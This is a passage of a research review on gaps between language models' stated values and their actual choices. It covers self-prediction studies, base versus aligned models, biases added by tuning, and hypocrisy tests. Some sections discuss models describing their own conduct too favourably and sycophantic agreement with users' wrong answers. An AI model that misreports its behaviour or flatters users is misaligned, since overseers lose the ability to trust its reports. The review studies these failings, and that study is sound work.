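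The models' self-ratings correlated .36 with their choices. With only 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to .66. The average gap is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a model's self-rating poorly predicts whether it will choose more generously than another model.

Andric asked the models how generous they are, but not how generous people or other models are. A model that overrates itself by 12 points might overrate everyone else by 12 points too, which would be general optimism like GPT-4's about dictator games. The students in the daffodil study, by contrast, were much more accurate about their peers than about themselves.

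### Forecast, ideal or report

When a model says that it would report a burglar, the statement could be at least three things. It could be an ideal, which repeats what the model treats as right. It could be a forecast based on general knowledge about how assistants behave. Or it could be a report that draws on whatever inside the model will produce the choice. All three can give the same answer, but tests should be able to distinguish them.

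| If the statement is | Compared with another model's prediction | If training changes only the model's conduct |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal | No more accurate, unless the model lives up to its ideals | It stays the same |
| A forecast | About as accurate, if the other model has the same information | It stays the same until the model learns of the change |
| A report | More accurate | It changes too |

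Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) ran both tests in *Looking Inward*, mostly on matters with no moral content. They asked each model to predict something about its answer to a prompt, such as the answer's second letter or whether it would favor the option that makes more money. They then gave the model the prompt in a separate conversation and compared its answer with its prediction. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out their reasoning first.

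Without special training, the models predicted their own behavior about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on kinds of prompts not used in training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 70B's from 26.4% to 48.5%.

They also trained each model on the other's behavior, with the same number of examples. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted it correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

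Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its behavior had changed. On prompts where its answers were now different, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. On the questions closest to values, such as whether it had picked the wealth-seeking option, its predictions matched the new behavior 76% of the time. Those questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%.

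Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes internally what it would say and then reads off the property in question. If so, the trained models' statements about themselves are reports in the sense of the table. Peers who knew only five facts about a person predicted that person's behavior about as well as the person did, while a model given thousands of examples of another model's behavior predicted it less accurately than that model did. The comparison is limited, because predicting the second letter of an answer is very different from predicting whether someone will vote.

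The results give little reason to trust what an ordinary assistant says about its values, because the models' advantage in predicting themselves appeared only after training that ordinary assistants don't receive. Even the trained models failed to predict details of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. They also couldn't tell whether their answers were biased towards a user's opinion. Predicting whether an agent would report a padded expense claim in the middle of a long task is more like predicting the character's name than predicting the second letter of an answer.

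The whistleblower answers look more like ideals, because for most of the models tested they nearly coincide with what the model calls right. The match doesn't settle the question, because a model that really did report nearly every offense would give the same answers if it described its behavior accurately. Researchers could test this by training a model to overlook padded expense claims in its work, without any text about what is right or what it would do, and then asking again whether it would report them. If it still said yes, its answer wouldn't be a description of its own behavior.

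### What would count as the human asymmetry

The human finding rests on four quantities: what people predict of themselves (S), what they do (A), what they predict of others (O) and what the others do (B). The asymmetry is the difference between the two errors:

asymmetry = (S − A) − (O − B)

In the daffodil study, participants predicted their own behavior and that of their peers, who were also participants. The actual rate was therefore 43% for both forecasts, and the asymmetry is the difference between the forecasts, 83 − 56 = 27 points. Among people in one classroom, a difference between the average self-forecast and the average forecast of others is always an error. A model and the people it predicts are different populations, so a model that predicts 90% for itself and 50% for people may be right about both. For example, a model that reports every crime has no asymmetry if it correctly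 predicts that it will do so and that people report half of them.

| | Prediction of self (S) | Own conduct (A) | Prediction of others (O) | Others' conduct (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daffodils, students | 83% | 43% | 56% | 43% |
| Whistleblowing, six models | above 90% | not measured | about 50% | not measured |
| Altruism, 24 models | 77.5%, from ratings | 65.6% | not measured | not measured |

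None of these studies of models has data in all four columns, so none shows the human asymmetry in a model. Combining rows wouldn't help, because they cover different acts and models. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that models often describe themselves more favorably than they describe people. Models also rate themselves higher than their choices on a test would suggest, though the test doesn't quite match the ratings.

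The classroom comparison would work again if each model's peers were other models. Researchers could have 20 models process expense claims, including one that a colleague has padded by $200, and count how often each model takes the extra step of writing to the finance office. In separate conversations, they could ask each model how often it would do so and how often the other 19 would. Averaged over the group, the models' own rate and their peers' rate would again be the same, so if the models predicted a higher rate for themselves than for their peers, the difference would be an error.

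The same experiment could test Epley and Dunning's explanation if the researchers told each model that 43% of AI assistants had reported the claim. If the explanation holds for models, they would lower their forecasts for other assistants and leave their forecasts for themselves nearly unchanged. If they lowered both by about the same amount, they would be applying base rates more evenly than the Cornell students did.

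A control question where neither answer is more admirable, such as whether the model would sort the claims by date or by amount, would also help. Self-flattery should disappear there. If the models still mispredicted their own behavior, a general weakness at self-prediction, which Binder and colleagues found in models not trained for it, would explain the errors without imitation of human vanity.

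## Whether the gap appears in base models or only after post-training

A model that describes its own conduct too favorably may have learned to do so from human writing or from its training as an assistant. Researchers can find out which by giving the same test to a base model and to the aligned model made from it. Both went through the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from post-training. If the base model has a say-do gap, the gap comes from the text, and if only the aligned model has one, it comes from post-training. If both have a gap but one is larger, both stages contributed.

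Whether a gap has changed size can depend on the scale used to measure it. If post-training shifts words and acts equally in log-odds, the gap can still change in percentage points, as in the example of helping a stranger. Researchers who compare base and post-trained models should therefore report the gap on both scales.

### Getting a base model to answer

Base models are hard to question about values because they continue text instead of following instructions. *DailyDilemmas* (2024) tested base models on 30 of its everyday moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Llama-2-70B chose "Action 1" all 30 times, and Mixtral-8x7B repeated the prompt instead of answering. Scoring Llama's answers as moral choices would measure its tendency to pick the first option.

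Even when a base model answers, its measured gap can be smaller than the one it learned. Suppose a base model learns from its training text to endorse helping 90% of the time but to help only 50% of the time, and that on half the questions it ignores the wording and picks one of two options at random. Researchers would then see it endorse helping 70% of the time and measure a gap of 20 points. If post-training taught it to read every question and changed nothing else, the measured gap would double to 40 points, and researchers would wrongly conclude that post-training had created half of the gap.

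The input format also differs between the two versions. Developers train aligned models on text with special marks that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and these marks are unfamiliar to most base models. A comparison must therefore either change the prompt along with the model or use a single format that puts one version at a disadvantage.

Base models have also become a less reliable baseline. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have posted large numbers of assistant conversations online, and some of these end up in pretraining data. A gap in a recent base model could therefore come from the post-training of older assistants whose conversations it has read. Llama-3-70B's base model, unlike the two older ones, could decide the dilemmas, and *DailyDilemmas* suggests that Meta may have pretrained it differently. Assistant-style text in the pretraining data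 could be one such difference. Tice and colleagues trained one of their models on text with most discussion of AI removed, and a base model of that kind would make a better baseline.

### Predicting what people do in games

In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each with a base model and an aligned model from the same developer. They tested which version better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game.

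In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round, and the person accepts or rejects each offer. In the persuasion game, a seller who earns money from every sale tells the person whether a product is good, and the person decides whether to buy. This happens 20 times. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price, and either can walk away to trade with an outsider. The last kind consists of the prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The opponents were language models, although the participants didn't know this for certain.

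Each prompt gave the rules, the person's role and the history of the game so far. It ended partway through a data record, at the blank field for the decision, so the natural next word was the decision. The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to the words for the possible decisions, without having it write anything, and rescaled them to add up to 1, as Aher and colleagues had done.

Shapira and colleagues then correlated the predictions with what people chose, counting acceptance as 1 and refusal as 0. The version with the higher correlation won the comparison. They excluded a pair from a game if either model gave the decision words less than 80% of the probability on average, or if neither model reached a correlation of 0.3.

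| Game | Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Two repeated games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The filters removed more than half of the 480 possible comparisons, but without them base models still did better in 380 of the 480. Some differences were large. In bargaining, the base version of Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions. The aligned version had a correlation of −0.36, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused. The base version's typical lead in bargaining was 0.36 among models with at least 14 billion parameters and 0.22 among those with fewer than 3 billion.

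In the main comparison, each version received the format it was built for. When Shapira and colleagues gave both versions the same plain text, base models won five times as often as aligned ones. With both in the aligned model's chat format, the ratio was 5.3 to 1. The format may explain part of the 9.7 to 1 ratio in the main comparison, but it doesn't determine which version wins. The researchers also tried 14 changes to the prompt. Under four of them, including those that replaced the data record with looser endings, base models gave the decision words too little probability to be useful. Across the other ten, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. They won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided, and 100 to 6 when it described the player as seeking personal gain. The personal-gain result counts against the idea that aligned models lose only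 because they predict that players will be nice.

Aligned models won the first round, before there was any history, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively.

The researchers then tested settings with no history. The first test used 2,416 games in which two players each choose once between two options, with about 93,000 human decisions. Aligned models won 57 to 14 (4.1 to 1) overall and won on all 12 types of game. On 1,001 choices between two lotteries, they won 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1). Aligned models also did better in replications of operations-management experiments.

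Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training gives models a normative bias, which helps them predict people who behave as theory recommends but hurts their predictions when people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. In the one-shot games, people's choices correlated 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. The aligned models' predictions correlated 0.41 with it on average, and the base models' 0.28. On this account, post-training would have put more weight on prescriptive text without erasing what the model knows about conduct. The cases where aligned models predicted better than base models support the second part, since a model that had simply lost ability should have predicted worse in every case.

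Closeness to equilibrium is evidence only that aligned models follow textbook theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, that theory recommends defecting, whereas a rater would probably prefer cooperation.

Base models may also lead because they are good at continuing patterns in the transcripts. From the second round of the persuasion game and the two repeated games, the transcript shows the person's earlier choices. A model could score well by predicting that the person will repeat them, even if it had learned nothing about retaliation. This works less well for bargaining, where a game ends at the first acceptance, so the history contains only refusals. Comparing the models with a program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice would show how much of the lead comes from continuing patterns.

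The 120 pairs are also not all independent tests, since Alibaba's Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons. In three pairs, the "base" model is a version of Code Llama that Meta had specialized in Python, and the aligned model was trained from the same parent model rather than from that version.

Above all, Shapira and colleagues measured how well models predict people, not whether models act as they say. In the hotel case, this corresponds to estimating how many hotels will turn the couple away. Correlation also ignores the overall level of a prediction. A model that overestimated the acceptance rate by 20 percentage points in every case would score as well as one that got the rate right. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4's exaggerated expectations of generosity came from post-training. The lottery results also don't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that models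 expect people to be too rational, because that effect appeared after step-by-step reasoning, and these models had no chance to reason.

### Predicting what people say

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, studied the other half of the human gap, what people say when asked. They had models predict how groups of Americans answer opinion polls, such as how many Southerners think a woman is likely to lose a promotion to a less qualified man. They chose base models because earlier work had found that they predict such answers better than aligned models. Shapira and colleagues describe the aligned models in Suh's comparison as "dramatically worse". Suh and colleagues note that aligned models tend to put nearly all their probability on one answer, while people in real groups disagree.

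A base model can predict people's survey answers better than an aligned model and still predict them poorly. Suh and colleagues measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers, where 0 is a perfect match. On one set of polls, a guess that treats every answer as equally likely scored 0.178. The base model of Llama 2 7B did only slightly better at 0.173, and that of Llama 3 70B scored 0.138. Two samples of real respondents differed by 0.031. Training the models on about 70,000 survey results reduced their distances to 0.106 and 0.094, respectively.

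Base models are therefore probably better for simulating human say-do gaps, and base models trained on human answers are probably better still. But the polls and the games involve different people and subjects, so the two studies don't show that any base model reproduces a gap between what people say and what they do.

### Biases that surface after instruction tuning

Other teams have compared base and post-trained models to trace human-like inconsistencies in models' own choices. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), the study that did most to raise suspicion about post-training, tested three such inconsistencies. In the certainty effect, many people prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, but when both chances are four times as high, many choose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. Belief bias makes people accept an argument more readily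 when its conclusion sounds true. In the decoy effect, adding a clearly inferior product draws people towards the product it most resembles.

The bias score is the share of answers that pick the tempting option when the bias should operate, minus the share that pick it when it shouldn't. A model that picks it 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second scores 0.20. The table gives some scores for base models and for the versions their developers tuned to follow instructions (and, for GPT-3, also trained on human feedback). The belief bias scores are for valid arguments.

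| Model | Certainty effect, base | Certainty effect, tuned | Belief bias, base | Belief bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| T5 | 0.09 | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

The simplest interpretation is that post-training created these biases. But the researchers scored the two versions differently, because the base models kept generating more questions instead of answers. The tuned models wrote their own answers. For the base models, the researchers compared the probability of each possible answer after the full question with its probability after the word "Answer:" alone, to correct for phrases that are likely regardless of the question. Even with this correction, GPT-3's base model chose the last option almost every time in the decoy test.

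When the researchers put example questions about arbitrary matters, such as whether to choose a white or a black shirt, before the real one, the certainty effect in Mistral's base model rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the level of the tuned version. The examples didn't involve gambles and showed only what an answer looks like, which suggests that the base model already had the bias but didn't show it because it hadn't picked up how to answer. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this explanation can't account for all the results in the table.

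In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) returned to the question of where such biases come from. They used two base models that had changed in opposite directions during instruction tuning. On the belief bias test in the table, OLMo had moved from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5 from −0.03 to 0.50. In a method they called cross-tuning, they trained each base model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times each with different random starting points. They then measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

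The models' biases mostly resembled those of other models with the same base. If the instruction data had caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have resembled each other instead. On a score from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly a grouping separates the models, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. All three values are low, so the groups overlap a great deal, but the base model clearly mattered more than the instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained on the same two sets of conversations showed the same pattern.

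The follow-up shows that comparing a base model with its tuned version can be misleading. OLMo and T5 both scored near zero on these tests as base models, so the comparison would have suggested that post-training caused the bias. Yet the base model largely determined the direction of the bias that emerged after tuning. A say-do gap could likewise appear only after tuning and still come from the base model.

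Even if the biases come from the base model, they may not come from its training text. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in training text, and either could explain why their biases differ. Itzhak and colleagues didn't train new models on different text because it would have cost too much. They also adjusted only a limited set of added parameters during tuning, which may have left the base model's tendencies more intact than tuning all the parameters would have.

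*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examines why Llama 3.1 8B agrees with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. Some parts of the network already pick up the user's opinion in the base model, and post-training strengthens this effect. The ten parts with the strongest effect in the aligned model averaged 0.116 there, compared with 0.051 in the base model. Choosing the ten strongest from the aligned model exaggerates the increase, but a line fitted across all such parts also suggests that the effect grew by about a third. The parts that retrieve the correct answer hardly changed. This comparison implies that the model's tendency to say what the user thinks comes from both pretraining and post-training.

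### Doing nothing and saying no

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares three versions of a model, which helps to separate biases that come from learning to answer questions from those that come from what developers reward. Comparing only a base model and its post-trained version can't separate the two. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first of the paper's four studies gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 people and four aligned models. The models were more altruistic than people and favored doing nothing in the dilemmas more than people did.

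The models' altruism depended heavily on whether it required action. In the examples in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a man hates his job, but it helps a lot of people. One version asks whether he should quit, and the other asks whether he should stay. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant taking action. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant leaving things as they were.

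The models also tended to say no. Reversing a question, so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant, changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7. This tendency can create the appearance of a say-do gap. If a model answers "no" to both "Is it all right to keep a lost wallet?" and "Do you hand it in?", its answers seem inconsistent, but the tendency to say no may explain both. Researchers who study say-do gaps should therefore ask every question both ways.

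In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared the base model of Llama 3.1, its chatbot version and Centaur, which its developers made by training Llama further on human answers from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong biases toward inaction and "no". A confused base model might show no bias because it isn't really answering, which is the problem that Mistral's example questions exposed. But Centaur had learned to answer experimenters' questions and still showed neither bias. So the cause is probably chatbot training in particular, as Maier argues, rather than any training that makes a model able to answer. The study covers one family of models and tests moral advice rather than conduct, but it is the best evidence here that post-training can introduce an inconsistency of its own.

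Post-training doesn't change every model in the same way, either. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how much models favor a person's own preferences over the customs of their culture. Post-training moved Llama strongly and Qwen mildly toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward custom. Post-training might therefore widen the say-do gap in one company's models and narrow it in another's.

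### The study that is missing

A search found no study that measures both stated and enacted values in the base and aligned versions of one model. *DailyDilemmas* compared the choices of the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B and found that the aligned version's choices favored positive emotions more, while the two versions' cultural values were almost the same. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) includes an exploratory comparison of how the values expressed by the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5 32B change under hostile wording and pressure, using identical scenarios, prompts and scoring. Both studies measure what models say or choose in a prompt, without a separate test of conduct.

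*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) measures a gap between belief and action before and after training a model on human answers. It also criticizes Shen and colleagues for not measuring people's gap on the same items. Each participant, human or simulated, guesses which of several targets the defenders are most likely to have secured, then chooses one to attack. Attacking the target they think is best defended counts as a gap. The model did this almost every time before training, and less than half the time after training on a quarter of one group's answers. A gap near 100% looks more like a misread task than human inconsistency, since choosing targets at random would produce a smaller gap. The training also used human answers to the experiment itself, so the improvement doesn't show what ordinary post-training does.

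The missing study needs a third version between the base and aligned models, one that can answer questions but has had no training on values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes a way to make one. The researchers used a model to remove every example that touched on any of a list of values from a large set of training conversations, which left 19,748. They trained base models on these, then trained separate copies, each to prefer answers that favored one value.

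The middle version matters because base models are noisy. The figures in this table are invented and assume, as in the earlier example, that a base model answers half the questions at random.

| Version tested | Gap inherited from text | Gap created by training on values | Half from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 points | 0 | 10 |
| After value-neutral training | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| After training on values | 40 | 40 | 40 |

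A researcher who tested only the first and last versions would see the gap grow in every column, and would conclude from the first column that the gap came from both sources. Each explanation predicts a different result in the middle row. Testing that middle version would also reveal a gap like the biases in OLMo and T5, which appeared only after the models learned to follow instructions.

To measure stated principles, researchers could ask the base and post-trained versions whether a hotel should honor a booking when the guest's surname sounds foreign, and also ask the reverse question to detect a habit of saying no. To measure behavior, they could have each version continue a booking system's log, in which the next entry either confirms the room or declines it, since base models are good at continuing logs. Some bookings should differ only in room size or date, to measure how often the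 model declines for no reason. Researchers could also give hotel clerks the same questions and log, because they need the clerks' answers to tell whether a gap in the base model resembles the human one.

If the gap appeared in the middle version, researchers could swap the values training between two base models, as Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data. A gap that stayed with the base model after the swap would point to pretraining. To attribute the gap to the text itself, researchers would need two base models of the same design and size, one trained on much less text about people who fail to do what they say.

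## Tests of moral hypocrisy applied to language models

Some say-do gaps have innocent causes, such as forgetting, but calling a gap hypocrisy implies blame. Psychologists and AI researchers use the word for three different failings. Conflicting judgment is endorsing a principle in general but ignoring it when judging a particular case. A double standard is condemning in others what one does oneself. Moral pretense is wanting to look moral without making the sacrifices that being moral requires. Conflicting judgment requires only two inconsistent answers, while moral pretense also requires something to gain.

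The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues demonstrated moral hypocrisy in experiments they began publishing in 1997. Each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger, who would believe that chance had decided. One task could earn raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. About four in five people gave themselves the task with raffle tickets, although very few said afterward that this was the most moral thing to do. Batson then gave people a coin and a note saying that most participants thought flipping it was the fairest method. About half flipped it, in private. Nearly nine in ten of them gave themselves the raffle task, about the same share as among people who didn't flip. If ten people flip honestly, nine or more of them will win only about 1% of the time. When people decided in front of a mirror, half of those who flipped the coin got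 the raffle task.

In 2007, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno measured a double standard with a similar choice, between a short, easy task and a long, tedious one. Most people gave themselves the easy task, and they rated this as fairer than other participants did after watching a stranger do the same. In a follow-up study, the difference disappeared when people had to remember a string of digits while giving their ratings, so excusing oneself seems to take some thought.

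In both experiments, people got something out of the behavior they excused. Most tests of hypocrisy in language models offer the model nothing.

### Principles and particular cases

The earliest of these tests, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024), looked for conflicting judgments. It used two instruments from moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A 30-item questionnaire asks how much each concern matters in general, and a set of 68 vignettes asks how wrong particular acts are, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 both instruments in a single conversation, 100 times in each order. They dropped Llama 2 because its wordy answers exceeded its length limit, and Gemini Pro because it gave only three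 usable responses.

They first checked whether the answers within each instrument agreed with one another, using a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. For k items about the same concern,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of their total)

If the items rise and fall together, their total varies much more than the separate items do, and α approaches 1. They then tested whether the questionnaire scores predicted the vignette ratings. R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that the scores account for.

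| | α, questionnaire | α, vignettes | R², vignettes predicted from questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.17 to 0.38 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

People's questionnaire scores for a moral concern always predicted their ratings of vignettes about that concern. GPT-4's scores did so only for loyalty. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings of every kind of vignette, including those about fairness and liberty. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models "behaved as hypocrites".

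A low R² alone can't show that a model is hypocritical. Among people, scores vary because different people hold different values, so R² measures whether those who care more about fairness also judge cheating more harshly. The 100 runs of a model all come from one network and differ only in the shuffled order of the items and the random choice of words. A model that had fixed values and applied them perfectly would give nearly the same answers every time, leaving almost no variation to explain and an R² near zero. This nearly happened in one condition, where Claude's answer to each of the 30 questionnaire items was the same in every run. The researchers attribute Claude's low α to this, and it affects R² just as much.

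A high R² would not rule out hypocrisy either. If everyone rated cheating exactly one point less wrong than their professed concern for fairness implied, the questionnaire would predict the vignette ratings perfectly, even though everyone was judging more leniently than their principles require.

The low figures do show, more narrowly, that a model's earlier answers mostly didn't guide its later ones, even though both instruments were in the same conversation. In a run where the model happened to stress loyalty, for example, it could have drawn on those answers when it reached the second instrument. Nunes and colleagues suggest that models learn which answers go with questionnaires and which go with vignettes, because texts of each kind appear together in training, but can't relate the two. That is close to the view that models learn from separate kinds of text, although both instruments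 ask for moral opinions and neither involves conduct.

The researchers write that most people are not hypocrites by this measure, because their judgments of particular wrongs largely follow their professed values. Most of Batson's participants were hypocrites, judged by what they did with a coin. A person can pass the questionnaire test and fail the coin test, so the models' failure on the questionnaire doesn't show how they would behave when fairness is against their interests.

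### High-minded reasons

Tests that compare a model's reasons with its choices come a little closer to measuring conduct. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem and a case about a broken promise. They prompted the models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The lowest stages are about avoiding punishment, stage 4 is about keeping to rules and social order, and stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as human rights.

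The automated judges placed 86% of the models' answers in stages 5 and 6, where Kasat and colleagues put about 20% of human adults. They placed 10% of the answers at stage 4, where around half of adults are. Some models, including gpt-oss-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave lofty justifications for choices that the judges considered typical of stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral decoupling" and attribute it to training that teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning separately from the decision.

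Across all the models, reasons and choices mostly matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Counting the mismatches also assumes that a choice has a stage, but Kohlberg scored people's reasons. In his best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug to save his dying wife, and people at any stage can defend either choice. "He'll go to prison" and "property rights protect everyone" are both reasons not to steal it, but they belong to different stages. A judge that assigns a stage to the decision alone is guessing at an unstated reason, so a mismatch between that guess and the stated reason isn't clearly an inconsistency in the model.

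The evidence that post-training is responsible is also weak. Kasat and colleagues point to a Qwen model specialized in coding, which they say uses sparser moral vocabulary and scores at a lower stage than its general-purpose counterparts. But in their table of averages, the coding model scores 5.33, higher than GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen model closest to it in size (5.00). They tested no base models. They acknowledge that the highest stages resemble what post-training rewards, so a high score may only mean that the scoring scheme and the training favor the same phrases.

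### When a gap is a principle

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, a healthcare study by Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), shows how easily a model's disagreement with people can look like hypocrisy. The researchers described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom drank heavily, used drugs or smoked, while the other did none of these. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning (19 configurations in all), and compared the answers with those of people in a 2024 study.

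In one set of scenarios, the models and the people agreed that Patient B was responsible for the harmful behavior, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. In another set, participants had to give the kidney to Patient A, give it to Patient B or decide at random. Of the people, 67.6% chose Patient A. The reasoning models chose Patient A 9.4% of the time and the other models 24.7%, and most of the remaining answers were to decide at random.

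Hosseini and colleagues also asked whether it would be unfair to decide on the basis of Patient B's behavior. On a seven-point scale of agreement, the models averaged 5.6 and people 3.9. The models regard the patient as responsible but think it unfair to let this affect who gets a kidney, and they choose accordingly. Without the fairness question, their answers could be reported as a large gap between judgment and action. Hosseini and colleagues instead describe the models as internally consistent, despite the title of the paper. They also read the reasoning of models that had rated the patient highly responsible and then chosen at random. Most had acknowledged the responsibility and set it aside for the sake of equal treatment.

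Two models departed from the pattern but still did not behave like people. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% of people. Models also judged Patient B much less harshly if he'd had no access to information about the risks, while people's ratings barely changed. Informed consent is a founding principle of medical ethics, so the models' answers are closer to a textbook on the subject than to the public's answers.

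Hosseini and colleagues argue that training on raters' preferences can't fully explain this, because the models actively endorse random choice and do so more firmly when they reason. But post-training can teach a model to profess a principle as well as to follow it. The study includes no base models, so it can't rule out that post-training did both here.

The models also had nothing to lose by being fair, since a model that recommends a lottery for kidneys doesn't need a kidney. Batson's participants endorsed the coin flip too, and some of them flipped the coin, but they could lose raffle tickets by obeying it.

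### Condemning one's own reasoning

The strongest reported result on double standards comes from Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They ran five experiments on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with more than 5,000 trials. The experiments were based on a 2019 study of people that Banaji co-wrote. In that study, people used their beliefs about how many doctors are men to estimate whether a man or a woman at a hospital was the doctor. They then condemned a stranger, Person X, for using the same kind of reasoning to conclude that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had, and many called Person X sexist.

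In the main experiment, each model first estimated which of two people, a man and a woman, was an aircraft's pilot and which was its flight attendant. It revised its estimate after being told that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. After unrelated trivia questions in the same conversation, it rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, with 4 as neutral. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, while GPT-4o's were 2 on every item and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models show this human failing more strongly than people do.

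The models' own numbers give them a defense that people lack. The chance that someone who performed surgery is a doctor follows from Bayes' rule:

P(doctor | surgery) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the chance that the person is the doctor before anyone mentions surgery, d is the share of doctors who perform surgery, and n is the share of nurses who do. GPT-4o's typical estimate of p was 73% for the man, which leaves 27% for the woman. Suppose, for illustration, that n is a tenth of d. The chance of being the doctor is then 96% for a man who performed surgery and 79% for a woman who did, so Person X is right. People tended to think that some nurses perform surgery, so by their own estimates the conclusion they condemned was correct.

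In a separate experiment about the hospital, the models estimated n as exactly zero in 99% to 100% of trials. When n is zero, p cancels out, and any man or woman who performed surgery is certainly a doctor. On that estimate, the man and the woman are equally likely to be doctors, as both models answered every time in the pilot study that asked them, and Person X is wrong. A low accuracy rating is then correct, and it isn't strange to find a false claim in favor of men unfair.

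Vitali and Banaji also consider the defense that the models may take Person X to be prejudiced. They reply that each model had just made a "man is more likely" assessment in the same conversation. But each model made that assessment when all it knew about the man and woman was that one of them was the pilot. After the evidence came in, 75% of GPT-4o's estimates and 89% of Claude's gave the person who had spoken to air traffic control at least a 95% chance of being the pilot. This only partly defends the models, because some of their estimates stayed lower than their own figures implied. A test for a real double standard would have Person X say that the man is probably the doctor before anyone has performed surgery. GPT-4o itself gives the man a 73% chance at that point, so it would be applying a double standard if it condemned Person X.

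The pilot studies also weaken the claim that the models copied the human failing. People condemned Person X strongly when the profession was doctor but less when it was butcher, firefighter or construction worker, presumably because those jobs carry less prestige. The models condemned him about equally for every profession. Their explanations used words such as "gender" and "outdated", and seldom "sexist", the word people favored. An inherited habit should appear in the same circumstances as the human one. The models' behavior looks more like a general rule against inferring jobs from gender, which they could have learned from prescriptive text or in post-training.

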